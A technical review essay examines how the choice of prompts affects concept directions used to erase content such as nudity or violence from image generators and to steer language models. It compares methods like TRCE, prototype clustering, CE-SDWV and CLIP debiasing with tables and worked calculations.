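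Single word pairs are no more consistent. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, a 2020 paper, classified 320 professions as leaning male or female, using ten different base pairs such as "she" and "he" or "her" and "his". Agreement between the ten, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.29 to 0.45 depending on the measure of bias. "Professor" leaned male with some pairs and female with others. A very small change in the direction can reverse the classification of a profession that is close to neutral, so low agreement does not prove that the directions were far apart.

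In an image generator, the choice of words and the mixing act together. TRCE's standard edit uses 20 synonyms for the concept in each of 15 sentence templates. Chen and colleagues varied the number of each and again counted the prompts that still produced nudity:

| Number used | Synonyms varied: I2P | Synonyms varied: adversarial | Templates varied: I2P | Templates varied: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
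| 1 | 20% | 57% | 25% | 51% |
| 2 | 20% | 48% | 23% | 45% |
| 5 | 15% | 31% | 17% | 32% |
| 10 | 11% | 22% | 7% | 17% |
| 15 | – | – | 5% | 10% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% | – | – |
| 30 | – | – | 5% | 10% |
| 50 | 6% | 7% | – | – |

The templates only supply visual contexts, without mentioning nudity, yet using too few of them did about as much harm as using too few synonyms. We would expect this if the end-of-text vector blends the concept with its sentence, because an edit fitted to one sentence would then transfer poorly to others. Chen and colleagues normalised the formula so that a longer list of prompts would not get more weight, but each added template also adds prompts, so some of the improvement could come from smaller sampling error.

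### One behaviour, seven kinds of prompt

None of these experiments reports the angle between directions from different wordings. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), measured this angle in the language model Llama 2-7B-Chat. A steering vector is a mean difference between activations, added during generation to encourage a behaviour. Braun computed steering vectors for 36 behaviours and personality traits, each with its own set of multiple-choice questions.

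For each behaviour, Braun wrote the prompts in seven ways, using one or more of three elements: an answer already filled in at the end, an instruction at the start to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Braun left out the bare question because it contains no contrast. Each vector came from 250 pairs of prompts. The cosines between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

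The lowest values are partly due to where Braun read the activation. When the prompt ended with an answer, Braun read it at the answer, and otherwise at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to produce one. Braun points out that these two positions serve different purposes. But even among the prompts that ended with an answer, the cosines went down to 0.25, and among the others they lay between 0.32 and 0.44. Sampling error is too small to explain such low cosines. Based on Braun's convergence figures for the prompts with only an answer added, directions estimated from two separate samples of 250 pairs would have a cosine of at least 0.91 for most behaviours.

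On average, all seven kinds of vector shifted the model towards the intended behaviour about equally well. A behaviour that was easy to steer with one kind was usually easy to steer with the others. The agreement was much weaker for individual questions, where the vectors from prompts with five examples even correlated negatively with many of the rest. With every kind of prompt, the vector shifted the model in the wrong direction on between 29 and 43 per cent of the test questions.

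Braun concludes that different wordings give different straight-line approximations to the same behaviour, which the model represents nonlinearly. Braun also concludes that how reliably one can steer a behaviour depends more on the model's representation of it than on the wording of the prompts.

The variation in direction should carry over to image generators in some form, because their text encoders also use self-attention, but its size may differ. Braun's prompts differ by whole instructions and worked examples, while image prompts often differ by a few words, so the range of 0.07 to 0.86 is not an estimate for CLIP or T5. The nonlinear explanation is plausible, given the curved concepts that Butt and colleagues found in FLUX.1, but the similar averages could also arise without it. Suppose that only one direction, *u*, affects the outcome, and that two vectors each have a cosine of 0.5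 with *u*, while their remaining components are orthogonal to each other. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.25, but adding either one at the same length moves the model equally far along *u*.

This example also shows why the second conclusion is a poor guide to erasure. When adding a vector, one can make up for a cosine of 0.5 by adding more of it. Projection doesn't allow this, and projecting out either vector would remove only a quarter of a component along *u*. Erasure also has to work on individual prompts, where Braun's vectors differed most. TRCE's results are further evidence of this, since changing only the prompt set reduced the remaining nudity on I2P from 25 to 5 per cent.

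Another reason for caution is how quickly the vectors settled. For prompts with an instruction and no filled-in answer, ten pairs were enough to reach a cosine above 0.95 with the full estimate for most behaviours. Braun attributes this to the instruction, which makes the pairs' difference vectors agree more closely. But the difference vectors may also agree because the instructions share wording. Closer agreement between pairs predicted better steering across the 36 behaviours, but the kinds of prompt with closer agreement did not steer clearly better, as one would expect if some of the agreement had nothing to do with the behaviour.

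### When the sentence matters less

There is also evidence that CLIP's text embeddings are more orderly than all this suggests. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, asked whether the embedding of a phrase like "a green house" is approximately a sum,

*u*<sub>green house</sub> ≈ *u*₀ + *u*<sub>green</sub> + *u*<sub>house</sub>,

where *u*₀ is the average over all combinations of the colours and objects in the set. They call the other two terms "ideal words". The ideal word for "green" is the average embedding of all the green objects minus *u*₀, so subtracting the ideal word for "red" from it gives a mean-difference estimate over a full grid of contexts. If the sum were exact, "green" minus "red" would be the same vector for every object, and the choice of objects would not matter.

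Their theory covers CLIP's pooled embeddings, which CLIP compares with images. In their model of CLIP, the dot product of a text vector and an image vector equals the logarithm of the pair's joint probability, up to a constant. If that probability is a product of a colour factor and an object factor, the dot product is therefore a sum of a colour term and an object term. They prove that the embeddings are additive exactly when colour and object are independent given any image, provided the image vectors span the whole space.

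The sums fit well in practice, but exactly how well is unclear. For 28,175 combinations of an adjective and a noun, the average distance between an embedding and the sum that approximates it was 0.23, against 0.78 between two embeddings. For 192 descriptions of shoes, the figures were 0.16 and 0.58. Trager and colleagues describe these as squared distances, which would mean the sums account for only 41 and 45 per cent of the variance. But their figures cannot all be squared distances. For the shoes, an encoder with random weights gave 0.10 and 0.14, and if those were squared distances, the plain average of all the embeddings would fit better than the supposedly best sum. If the figures are ordinary distances, the sums account for more than 80 per cent of the variance.

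Estimates were worse when Trager and colleagues used captions that named only the adjective or only the noun. The distance rose from 0.23 to 0.43 for the first set and from 0.16 to 0.51 for the shoes. On this evidence, a keyword alone is a less representative wording of a concept than a full sentence.

Some of the additive structure comes from repeated words rather than meaning. Phrases built from a template stayed roughly additive even in the encoder with random weights, because they shared tokens. The words "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" share no tokens, and they showed this structure only in the trained encoder. A good additive fit within one template is therefore weak evidence that another template, or a synonym, would give the same direction.

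The same word can give directions with visibly different effects, depending on the contexts used to compute them. Given "a photo of a green house", Stable Diffusion 2.1 blends the two words and produces something like a greenhouse. Trager and colleagues computed the ideal word for "green" from several objects, and adding it to "house" produced houses painted green. When they computed it from "house" alone and increased its strength, the pictures looked more and more like greenhouses. They computed both directions from the full sequence of token vectors that conditions the generator.

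Within these simple phrases, colour directions computed from one set of objects also worked on a different set, although Trager and colleagues had to double the strength of the object's vector to keep the object in the centre of the picture. The additive fit was measurably worse for sets of phrases that included idioms, such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple". When the researchers added a third term for the setting, "on the beach" and "on a street" worked, but "underwater" and "in a volcano" gave poor images.

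## Can a single direction represent a broad concept?

Snoopy looks much the same in every picture, so prompts about him differ mainly in their context, whereas violent pictures may have very little in common. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, call concepts like Snoopy narrow and concepts like violence broad. They divide violence into facets such as bloodshed, gunfights and riots, and show examples in which two earlier methods, SAFREE and TRCE, suppress the bloodshed but leave the gunfights and riots. If a concept has several facets, an average over prompts mixes them in proportion to how often each appears in the prompt set.

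### Two facets and one average

Suppose that bloodshed and riots each move an embedding by a step of length 1, in perpendicular directions. If 80 per cent of the prompt pairs are about bloodshed and 20 per cent about riots, the mean difference is (0.8, 0.2), which is almost a direction for bloodshed alone. Projecting it out leaves most of the riots in place:

| Bloodshed : riots in the prompt set | Cosine with bloodshed | Cosine with riots | Bloodshed left after projection | Riots left after projection |
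|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 : 20 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 6% | 94% |
| 50 : 50 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 50% | 50% |

Adding more prompts in the same proportions would not change these figures, and balancing the facets only makes the removal equally incomplete for each. Projecting out the 50:50 direction moves the embedding of a prompt about bloodshed from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5). Half of the bloodshed remains, and the edit also pushes the embedding away from riots, which were not in the prompt. With sixteen equally common, perpendicular facets, projecting out their average would leave 94 per cent of each facet.

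Real facets probably share something. If each one consists of a shared component and an equally long component of its own, the average of two facets has a cosine of 0.87 with each, and the average of sixteen has a cosine of 0.73. Projecting out the average then leaves 25 and 47 per cent of each facet's squared length, respectively. One direction can therefore represent a broad concept adequately if its facets have a lot in common, but they may not. Even the theory behind concept algebra allows a concept with *L* values up to *L* − 1 dimensions.

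### One direction for each cluster

Cai and colleagues replace the single average with several, which they call prototypes. For each broad concept, they generate 400 prompts from templates and pair each with one that keeps the context but omits the concept. In one pair, both prompts describe an adult couple in a dressing room with the same lighting and camera angle, but "casual clothing" replaces "artistic nude silhouette".

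They then generate four images from each prompt, using the same random seeds for both prompts in a pair, and encode the images with CLIP's image encoder. Within each pair, they subtract every embedding without the concept from every embedding with it, which gives 16 differences per pair and 6,400 in total. Twelve of the 16 compare images from different seeds, so they also contain accidental differences in composition. These accidental differences would largely cancel in an average over all the embedding differences, but they can affect how the embedding differences cluster.

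K-means clustering sorts the differences into *K* groups, placing each difference in the group with the nearest average. These averages are the image prototypes. With *K* = 1, the only prototype is the average of all the differences, which is a mean-difference estimate in the space of image embeddings. Cai and colleagues use 16 prototypes for broad harmful concepts, two for characters and one for artistic styles.

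Stable Diffusion takes text embeddings as input, so each image prototype needs a textual counterpart, a short sequence of trainable vectors that replaces the word vectors at the input of CLIP's text encoder. These vectors start at random values and are trained for 2,000 steps to increase the cosine similarity between the encoder's end-of-text output and the image prototype.

When a user enters a prompt *c*, the program finds the textual prototype *p* with the highest cosine to it. If that cosine reaches a threshold τ, the program changes the noise prediction at each denoising step to

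ε(*z*) + α(ε(*z*, *c*) − ε(*z*)) − β(ε(*z*, *p*) − ε(*z*)),

where ε(*z*) is the prediction without a prompt, and α and β set the strengths. The clusters come from image embeddings, but the direction that the program finally subtracts is one among noise predictions. It also uses only one prototype per prompt, so in a scene with both a riot and bloodshed it may target just one of them.

Cai and colleagues tested how many prototypes a broad concept needs by doubling the number from 1 to 128. They tested "sexual" on the matching I2P prompts with NudeNet, a nudity detector, and "shocking" with Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images. As the number rose from 1 to 16, detections fell for both concepts, but so did the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts. For "sexual", erasure became substantially stronger at 16. Larger sets recovered much of the lost prompt agreement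 and still suppressed the concept well. For "shocking", the CLIP score stabilised at around 32 while the Q16 score stayed low. Cai and colleagues recommend about 16 prototypes, but from their description, 32 seems at least as good.

The improvement over one prototype fits the idea that a single average misses some facets. But using more prototypes also gives each prompt more chances to reach the threshold τ, so the program would intervene more often. That alone could lower both the detections and the CLIP score. Counting the interventions at each *K* would help separate the two explanations.

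Clustering also has a smaller advantage in the main comparison than the example pictures suggest. On I2P's violence prompts, Q16 flagged 40.1 per cent of the unedited model's images, 6.2 per cent with TRCE and 5.8 per cent with prototypes. Over all seven harmful categories, the figures were 35.6, 5.7 and 5.2 per cent. TRCE doesn't use clustering, but it fits its edit to many synonyms and sentence templates, which may cover much of the same variety.

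Cai and colleagues also looked up the words in CLIP's vocabulary closest to each prototype. The sixteen prototypes for "sexual" included separate ones for nudity, for lingerie and swimwear, and for shirtless men. Cai and colleagues attributed another of the sixteen to noise, and one whose closest words include people's names to bias in the training data. Five of the sixteen for "illegal activity" are about graffiti and painting. One for "violence" is closest to "bartender", "waitress", "hopper" and "bar". Clustering therefore finds the common kinds of difference between the images, and some of these are settings in which the concept tends to appear. If the program selected the bartender prototype for a harmless prompt about a bar, it would suppress the bar.

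### More contexts for the same keyword

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Concept is More Than a Word* that even a narrow concept needs more than its name. A prompt can describe Barack Obama as "the first Black U.S. president", so an erasure tied to his name may miss such prompts. Related keywords can also have similar embeddings, as "man" and "woman" do, so erasing one can damage the other.

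Pham and colleagues' remedy applies to methods that fine-tune the generator, so it changes the training prompts instead of computing a direction. A keyword-based method might train the model to treat "Barack Obama" as "a man". Pham and colleagues add the same context to both prompts, such as describing each person as waving, and use about 20 prompts per concept. GPT-5 writes the prompts, and a recognition model checks that each one reliably produces the concept.

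This does not work directly for UCE's edit of the cross-attention weights, because the embedding of a full prompt also contains its context. Erasing "Henry Cavill waving" in this way can damage waving too. For UCE they keep the keyword prompt and change only the vectors at the concept's tokens, to

α *e* + (1 − α) *c̄*,

where *e* is the original vector and *c̄* is the average of the vectors from several context phrases, such as "a man" and "an actor". They set α to 0.999. If the vectors have similar lengths, this turns *e* by about a tenth of a degree at most. Their version of UCE also adds the context phrases to the retain set, which seems a more likely source of any large effect than so small a rotation.

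They tested five methods with keywords and then with diversified prompts. For people and characters, a vision-language model rated how closely the images resembled the named subject, from 0 to 100. For nudity, the table counts exposed body parts that NudeNet found in images from the I2P prompts:

| Method | Ten erased celebrities (lower is better) | Other celebrities (higher is better) | Erased Mario (lower is better) | Nudity detections (lower is better) |
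|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.78 → 5.50 | 31.68 → 46.15 | 16.25 → 13.50 | 377 → 212 |
| UCE | 4.48 → 2.83 | 31.42 → 24.40 | 21.78 → 26.58 | 253 → 196 |
| AP | 13.55 → 6.10 | 14.97 → 51.15 | 12.70 → 8.60 | 355 → 172 |
| AGE | 18.84 → 12.59 | 6.98 → 12.59 | 11.03 → 6.00 | 300 → 244 |
| ACE | 29.45 → 13.53 | 76.72 → 75.05 | 0.28 → 1.05 | 39 → 49 |

Diversified prompts usually improved erasure, often by a lot. They did not help for Mario with UCE or ACE, or for nudity with ACE, which was already the strongest method on both concepts. The gains were about as large for celebrities as for nudity, so they are not evidence that broad concepts in particular need several directions. Varied contexts seem to help even when the concept is a single person, as TRCE's results with sentence templates suggested they would.

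The prompts also vary less than the argument about wording implies. They place "Henry Cavill" in different situations and combine "nudity" with different subjects, but they always use the same keyword, and more contexts for one name don't replace other ways of referring to the concept. When Pham and colleagues tested AP on prompts that describe Mario without naming him, diversified training reduced the resemblance only from 38.13 to 33.75. It reduced the resemblance more, from 39.63 to 14.94, against an attack that manipulates the noise to bring erased celebrities back.

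When ESD was used to erase Henry Cavill, more elaborate contexts improved the results up to the third of four levels of complexity, but the erasure was weaker at the fourth. One prompt at that level has him jogging across a bridge at dawn beside another man. Pham and colleagues suggest that the other content dilutes his identity as the image forms. The text encoder may also contribute. If the end-of-text token spread its attention evenly, his name would receive a third of it in "A photo of Henry Cavill waving" but only a ninth in the 18-word jogging prompt. Varying the number of prompts from 5 to 50, with simple contexts, made little difference.

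### A vocabulary for the concept

In *CE-SDWV*, Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) vary the words themselves and compute a subspace of text embeddings. They use GPT-4 to list words related to the target concept, then synonyms of those words. The vocabulary for sexual content includes "bare", "unclothed", "undressed" and "breast". They then use GPT-4 to write sentences about a man or a woman in many situations. A further step inserts the vocabulary words next to "man" or "woman", producing sentences such as "A naked man played guitar passionately at the concert."

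CLIP's text encoder turns each sentence into token vectors. Tu and colleagues keep the vectors at the vocabulary words and at the end-of-text positions, and stack them as the rows of a matrix. For sexual content, the matrix has 4,769 rows. They use singular value decomposition to find the matrix's leading directions, and keep five. They have no neutral prompts to subtract, so these directions can also contain whatever the sentences have in common besides the concept.

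CE-SDWV edits a user's prompt one token vector at a time. It appends the vector as a row to a version of the matrix rebuilt from the leading directions and decomposes the result again. It then sets the five largest singular values to zero and reads back the added row as the edited vector. This is a projection that removes the vector's components along five directions. It applies to every token, so it works even when the prompt contains no word from the vocabulary.

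Tu and colleagues also varied the number of vectors in the matrix from 50 to 4,000. Nudity detections stayed between 87 and 101 with no clear trend, but the quality of images from ordinary captions improved, with FID falling from 15.89 to 13.82. They conclude that a larger matrix represents the concept more accurately. The editing method may also contribute to this improvement. With only 50 rows, a token from the user's prompt has more influence on the leading directions and can shift them towards its own direction, so the projection would remove more of that token's meaning.

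For objects, they use the template "an image of {object} in {artistic style} style" and keep ten directions, twice as many as for sexual content. The CLIP vector for the object's name can't reflect the style, because the style comes later in the prompt, so most of the variation must come from the end-of-text vectors. An object may get ten directions because the prompts cover many styles, not because it is a broader concept than nudity.

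### How many directions to keep

The most direct evidence on this question comes from varying the number of directions in CE-SDWV. Without any edit, NudeNet found 743 exposed body parts in images from the I2P prompts. With the edit, it found:

| Directions removed | Detections | FID on ordinary captions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 314 | 13.52 |
| 3 | 243 | 13.56 |
| 5 | 84 | 13.66 |
| 7 | 78 | 13.78 |
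| 9 | 62 | 14.21 |

One direction eliminated 58 per cent of the detections and five eliminated 89 per cent, with little loss of image quality. Adding the second and third directions removed 71 more detections, while adding the fourth and fifth removed another 159. A direction that accounts for less of the variation in the vectors can therefore have a larger effect on the images.

A rule that keeps 95 per cent of the variance can discard a rare facet. Suppose that 96 per cent of the prompt pairs are about bloodshed and 4 per cent are about riots, with perpendicular steps of equal length. Without centring, the bloodshed direction accounts for 96 per cent of the sum of squares, so the rule keeps only that direction and the projection leaves the riot direction unchanged.

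Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CleanVideo*, state a theorem about how much of a concept the leading directions hold. It concerns hidden states in video generators, not text embeddings. For a noisy video *z*, a denoising step *t* and a target condition *c*\*, they define the concept's effect as

Δ*h*(*z*, *t*) = *h*(*z*, *t*, *c*\*) − *h*(*z*, *t*, ∅),

where *h* is the hidden state and ∅ is the empty condition. They collect many samples of Δ*h* in a matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ<sub>r</sub>. The share of the sum of squares outside the first *k* directions is

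ε<sub>k</sub> = (σ²<sub>k+1</sub> + … + σ²<sub>r</sub>) / (σ²₁ + … + σ²<sub>r</sub>).

According to the theorem, projecting out those *k* directions removes at least 1 − ε<sub>k</sub> of the concept's variance and leaves everything perpendicular to them unchanged.

The theorem assumes that text enters the network only through cross-attention, which excludes the joint attention used in FLUX. It also assumes that the attention weights are bounded, that *z* and *t* are sampled independently from bounded distributions, and that the network is approximately linear around each sample. Liao and colleagues present the theorem as an idealised motivation. CleanVideo itself learns to steer the hidden states towards a replacement, such as clothing, instead of projecting the concept out.

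The samples differ in video and denoising step, but they all use the same *c*\*. If *c*\* is the embedding of "a naked person", the theorem covers that condition but not "a person in their birthday suit". Liao and colleagues include varied and indirect wordings in CleanVideo's training prompts, but these aren't part of the theorem.

Even for the sampled condition, the proof establishes the bound only for the average over the samples, although the theorem states it for a single Δ*h*. With the 96 : 4 mixture, ε₁ is 0.04, but all the variance for riots is lost because it lies outside the first direction.

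The theorem also doesn't show that ε<sub>k</sub> is small for a small *k*. Its upper bound on the number of dimensions is 2*Hd*<sub>h</sub>*L*, for *L* cross-attention layers with *H* attention heads of width *d*<sub>h</sub>. Liao and colleagues' example, with one layer and 16 heads of width 64, gives 2,048 dimensions, which they compare with a hidden state of more than 10,000. In most transformers, however, the widths of the heads add up to the width of the hidden state, so even with one layer the bound is twice the number of dimensions available and adds no restriction.

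A high percentage can also describe a different subspace from the one a reader has in mind. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, erase groups of related concepts, such as the macaw and the bald eagle, while preserving the parent concept, "bird". They compute a subspace for "bird" from text embeddings of its descriptions. They then restrict the fine-tuning to directions perpendicular to that subspace, and vary how many of those directions it may use:

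| Directions | Share captured | CLIP score for parent concepts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.79% | 25.43 |
| 3 | 98.01% | 26.10 |
| 5 | 98.53% | 26.21 |
| 7 | 98.75% | 26.18 |
| 9 | 98.85% | 26.20 |

The percentages describe the perpendicular space in which the edit may act, so they don't mean that three directions represent 98 per cent of "macaw" or "bird". That space has hundreds of dimensions when the text vectors have 768 coordinates, so a single direction could account for nearly 90 per cent only if the calculation gives some directions far more weight than others. Three directions preserved the parent concepts almost as well as nine, but this does not establish how many would be needed to erase the macaw.

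## How does an error in the direction affect the erasure?

Projecting out a wrong direction leaves some of the concept in place and damages other concepts. Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, call these effects under-erasure and over-erasure. The size of both depends on the angle between the estimated direction and the true one, whatever caused the error.

### Two harms from one angle

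Let *v* be the true direction and *v̂* the estimate, both of length 1, with an angle *t* between them. Then

*v̂* = cos *t* · *v* + sin *t* · *u*,

where *u* is a vector of length 1, perpendicular to *v*, that stands for everything in the estimate besides the concept. If the prompts with nudity were mostly set on beaches, *u* could be the step from an ordinary setting to a beach. Statisticians call such an unwanted companion of the concept a confound.

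Projecting *v̂* out of the concept leaves

*v* − cos *t* · *v̂* = sin² *t* · *v* − sin *t* cos *t* · *u*,

which has length sin *t*. Projecting it out of the confound leaves

*u* − sin *t* · *v̂* = cos² *t* · *u* − sin *t* cos *t* · *v*,

so the confound loses a share sin² *t* of its own component.

| Cosine with the true direction | Angle | Concept's length that remains | Confound lost |
|---|---|---|---|
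| 0.99 | 8° | 14% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 31% | 10% |
| 0.90 | 26° | 44% | 19% |
| 0.80 | 37° | 60% | 36% |
| 0.50 | 60° | 87% | 75% |

The remaining length overstates how much of the concept survives. At a cosine of 0.8, the remainder has a component of 0.36 along the true direction and one of −0.48 along the confound. If the confound is beaches, a prompt for a nude figure in a city would keep about a third of the nudity component and, as in the example of bloodshed and riots, would also move away from beaches. How much of this appears in the picture depends on the rest of the network, so these figures do not predict the share of images that still show nudity.

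A sampling error and a systematic error that tilt the estimate by the same angle leave the same amount of the concept in place, but they damage other concepts differently. In the earlier example, where 60 per cent of the age pairs also changed the setting, the cosine was 0.86. Projecting out that estimate would leave 51 per cent of the length of the age step and remove 26 per cent of the setting step. With sampling error, *u* is a mixture of many unrelated peculiarities. If it pointed in a random direction within the remaining 767 dimensions of a CLIP vector, any one other concept would lose about 0.03 per cent on average. Heavy damage to one particular concept is therefore more likely to come from a systematic error.

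Erasure can also weaken a related concept when the estimated direction is correct. If the direction for swimwear had a cosine of 0.6 with the true direction for nudity, removing nudity perfectly would still remove 36 per cent of the swimwear component. More accurate prompts would not prevent this, because the model represents the two concepts with overlapping vectors.

Some erasers subtract more than a projection does. If an eraser subtracts α times the component along *v̂*, the fraction of the concept left along the true direction is 1 − α cos² *t*. At a cosine of 0.8, setting α to 1.56 reduces this to zero, but it also removes 56 per cent of the confound, compared with 36 per cent for a projection. CASteer's setting of 2 would make the concept's component negative and remove 72 per cent of the confound. A low rate of nudity detections is therefore weak evidence that the direction is accurate,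 because a strong enough eraser can compensate for an error of 37 degrees, though it also removes more of other concepts.

### The cost of removing many directions

A subspace can cover more of a concept than one direction, but projecting out each added direction also removes part of unrelated embeddings. Projecting out *k* of *d* dimensions removes, on average, *k*/*d* of a random vector's squared length. For a 768-dimensional CLIP vector, projecting out 50 dimensions removes 6.5 per cent on average.

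Projecting out a single random direction would remove about 0.1 per cent of an embedding's squared length, but projecting out another prompt's embedding can remove far more because real embeddings cluster. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (Chuang, Jampani and colleagues, 2023) reports cosines of 0.65 to 0.85 between the CLIP embeddings of prompts that name different things, such as a kind of bird and a kind of background. Projecting out one of two such embeddings removes between 42 and 72 per cent of the other's squared length.

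If the average cosine between prompts is 0.7, they share a component that makes up about 70 per cent of their squared length. Keyword embeddings and uncentred principal components tend to include this component, while pair differences mostly cancel it. The number of dimensions removed is therefore a poor measure of the damage. Erasing fifty directions computed from pair differences could remove less of an ordinary prompt's embedding than erasing one raw embedding.

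### Projection and calibration

Chuang and colleagues wanted to remove biases from CLIP, such as an association between doctors and men. They used the same projection as erasure methods, so their study is an early test of how a poor estimate of the direction affects the result. They warned that directions defined only by prompts "may be unstable and noisy", citing their own results and work on word embeddings, but they did not measure how much the directions varied.

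One test used Waterbirds, a collection of photographs of land birds and waterbirds in which the background often matches the bird. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing its embedding with those of prompts such as "This is a picture of a waterbird." If the prompt embeddings also contain information about the background, CLIP may mistake a waterbird in a forest for a land bird. The test therefore compares CLIP's average accuracy with its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

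For plain projection, Chuang and colleagues made the embeddings of eight background prompts, such as "This is a picture of a forest", the columns of a matrix *A*. They then multiplied the embedding of each bird prompt by

*P*₀ = *I* − *A*(*A*ᵀ*A*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ,

where *I* is the identity matrix. This removes everything in the span of the eight embeddings, including whatever the sentences share besides the background.

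Their improved method, calibration, adds pairs of prompts that ought to become identical once the background is gone, such as a land bird with a land background and a land bird with a water background. If *zᵢ* and *zⱼ* are the embeddings of such a pair and *S* is the set of pairs, the method finds the matrix *P* that minimises

‖*P* − *P*₀‖² + (λ/|*S*|) Σ ‖*Pzᵢ* − *Pzⱼ*‖².

The first term keeps *P* close to the plain projection, and the second penalises any difference left within a pair. The solution is

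*P*\* = *P*₀ (*I* + (λ/|*S*|) Σ (*zᵢ* − *zⱼ*)(*zᵢ* − *zⱼ*)ᵀ)⁻¹.

The more the pairs differ along a direction, the more the inverse shrinks the component along it. If the average squared difference along a direction is *q*, the component is multiplied by 1/(1 + λ*q*). With λ = 1,000, a *q* of 0.01 leaves 9 per cent of the component and a *q* of 0.0001 leaves 91 per cent. Calibration is thus a gradual version of removing the principal components of the pair differences, and it doesn't require choosing how many to remove.

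The results on Waterbirds, using the version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, were:

| Method | Worst combination | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited CLIP | 39.6% | 77.3% | 37.7 |
| Plain projection | 48.1% | 83.6% | 35.4 |
| Calibration, pairs without the bird | 57.5% | 81.4% | 23.9 |
| Calibration, pairs that name the bird | 74.0% | 78.7% | 4.7 |

Plain projection improved the average almost as much as the worst combination, so the gap between them hardly changed. The last two rows are the most informative for erasure because they use the same formula and differ only in the prompts. When the pairs named just the background, the gap was five times as large. On the CelebA photographs, the gap for hair colour was 32.4 without the class name and 2.2 with it. The unedited model had a gap of 6.4, so calibrating with prompts that omitted the class name was worse than not editing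 the model.

These differences appear to come from the estimate of the direction. Varying λ from 200 to 1,000 changed the Waterbirds gap only from 9.0 to 4.7, much less than changing the prompts did. The result also fits how a text encoder mixes words, since the direction from land to water may be different in a sentence about a bird.

The main table in the May 2023 version of the paper gives the same three figures for plain projection (61.4, 86.4 and 25.0) on CelebA with ResNet-50 and on Waterbirds with the larger ViT-L/14 encoder. One set is probably a copying error, so neither is reliable evidence about plain projection. This does not affect the figures in the table above.

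Chuang and colleagues then applied calibration to Stable Diffusion 2.1. They omitted *P*₀ because they wanted to balance the sexes in the pictures without removing sex from the prompts altogether. They computed the matrix from 80 professions, with pairs such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", and tested it on 20 others. The average distance between the two embeddings of a pair fell from 0.56 to 0.14 for the original 80 professions and from 0.54 to 0.16 for the 20 new ones, so the estimate transferred well. If the differences between paired embeddings had all been parallel, the formula would have left less than 1 per cent of the distance. It left about a quarter, which suggests that the differences varied in direction.

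The images changed less than the embeddings. Human annotators labelled 500 images from each model for the 20 new professions. The average imbalance was equivalent to an 83:17 split between the sexes before the edit and 76:24 after it. Neither model's images of carpenters included any women. A projection or calibration can thus remove most of a difference among text embeddings but leave most of its effect in the images, perhaps because the generator has its own bias when the prompt doesn't specify sex.

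### Raw prompts and differences

Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, point out that plain projection can also remove the profession along with sex. The embeddings of "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor" both encode "doctor", so projecting out their span removes it. Their method projects out only the difference between the two embeddings, which is the same choice as using a mean difference instead of a keyword. For each sex, they average the embeddings of several phrasings written by GPT-5, such as "man doctor" and "masculine doctor".

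They compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 34 occupations. The first column in the table measures imbalance for prompts that don't specify sex, from 0 (balanced) to 70.7 (only one sex). The other two concern prompts that do specify it. CLIP scores cover all such prompts, and the last column gives the share of images in which human annotators found the requested sex, for the five prompts with the lowest CLIP scores:

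| Method | Imbalance (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) | Requested sex shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 47.9 | 32.8 | 75.4% |
| Plain projection | 39.6 | 19.7 | 53.4% |
| Calibration | 41.5 | 20.7 | 56.6% |
| Lian and colleagues | 39.7 | 24.2 | 74.6% |

Plain projection and the new method reduced imbalance equally, but projection did far more damage to prompts that named a sex. The CLIP score fell from 32.8 to 19.7, as one would expect if projection had also removed the occupation.

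The change of direction may not explain the whole improvement, because Lian and colleagues also changed the eraser. Their formula balances the remaining bias against the change to the embedding, so it removes only part of the component along the estimated direction. When that component is small, the formula leaves about 38 per cent of it. Partial removal would preserve the sex requested in a prompt better than full removal, even with the same direction. The image experiment does not test the two changes separately. The mathematical guarantee covers only changes to the embeddings, and the CLIP score fell by more than a quarter even with the new method.

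An experiment on image retrieval keeps the eraser fixed and varies the prompts. The measure of gender skew was 20.3 without an edit, 13.4 with prototypes made only from the basic prompt, 14.1 with only the alternative phrasings, and 11.8 with both. The wording of the prompts had a modest effect here, much smaller than the effect that leaving out the bird had on Waterbirds.

### How the estimate enters a weight edit

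Methods such as UCE edit the key and value matrices of cross-attention, and the prompts enter through the formula for the change. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, write the objective as

‖(*W* + Δ)*C*₁ − *WC*\*‖² + ‖(*W* + Δ)*C*₀ − *WC*₀‖².

*W* is the original matrix and Δ is the change to find. The columns of *C*₁ are the embeddings of the concepts to erase, those of *C*\* are the embeddings of their anchors, and those of *C*₀ are the embeddings of the retain set. The first term makes each erased concept produce the same output as its anchor, and the second keeps the outputs for the retain set unchanged.

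The objective contains no concept direction, but its solution does. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, derive the solution for a single target *c* with anchor *c*\*. It changes the output for any text vector *p* by

Δ*p* = *W*(*c*\* − *c*) · (*c*ᵀ*N*⁻¹*p*), where *N* = *cc*ᵀ + *C*₀*C*₀ᵀ.

The first factor is the shift from the target's output to the anchor's, which is the same for every prompt. The second is the dot product of *p* with *N*⁻¹*c*, which determines how much of this shift *p* receives. *N*⁻¹*c* therefore serves as the direction used to detect the concept. Any confound in the embedding *c* also enters this direction, unless the retain set counteracts it.

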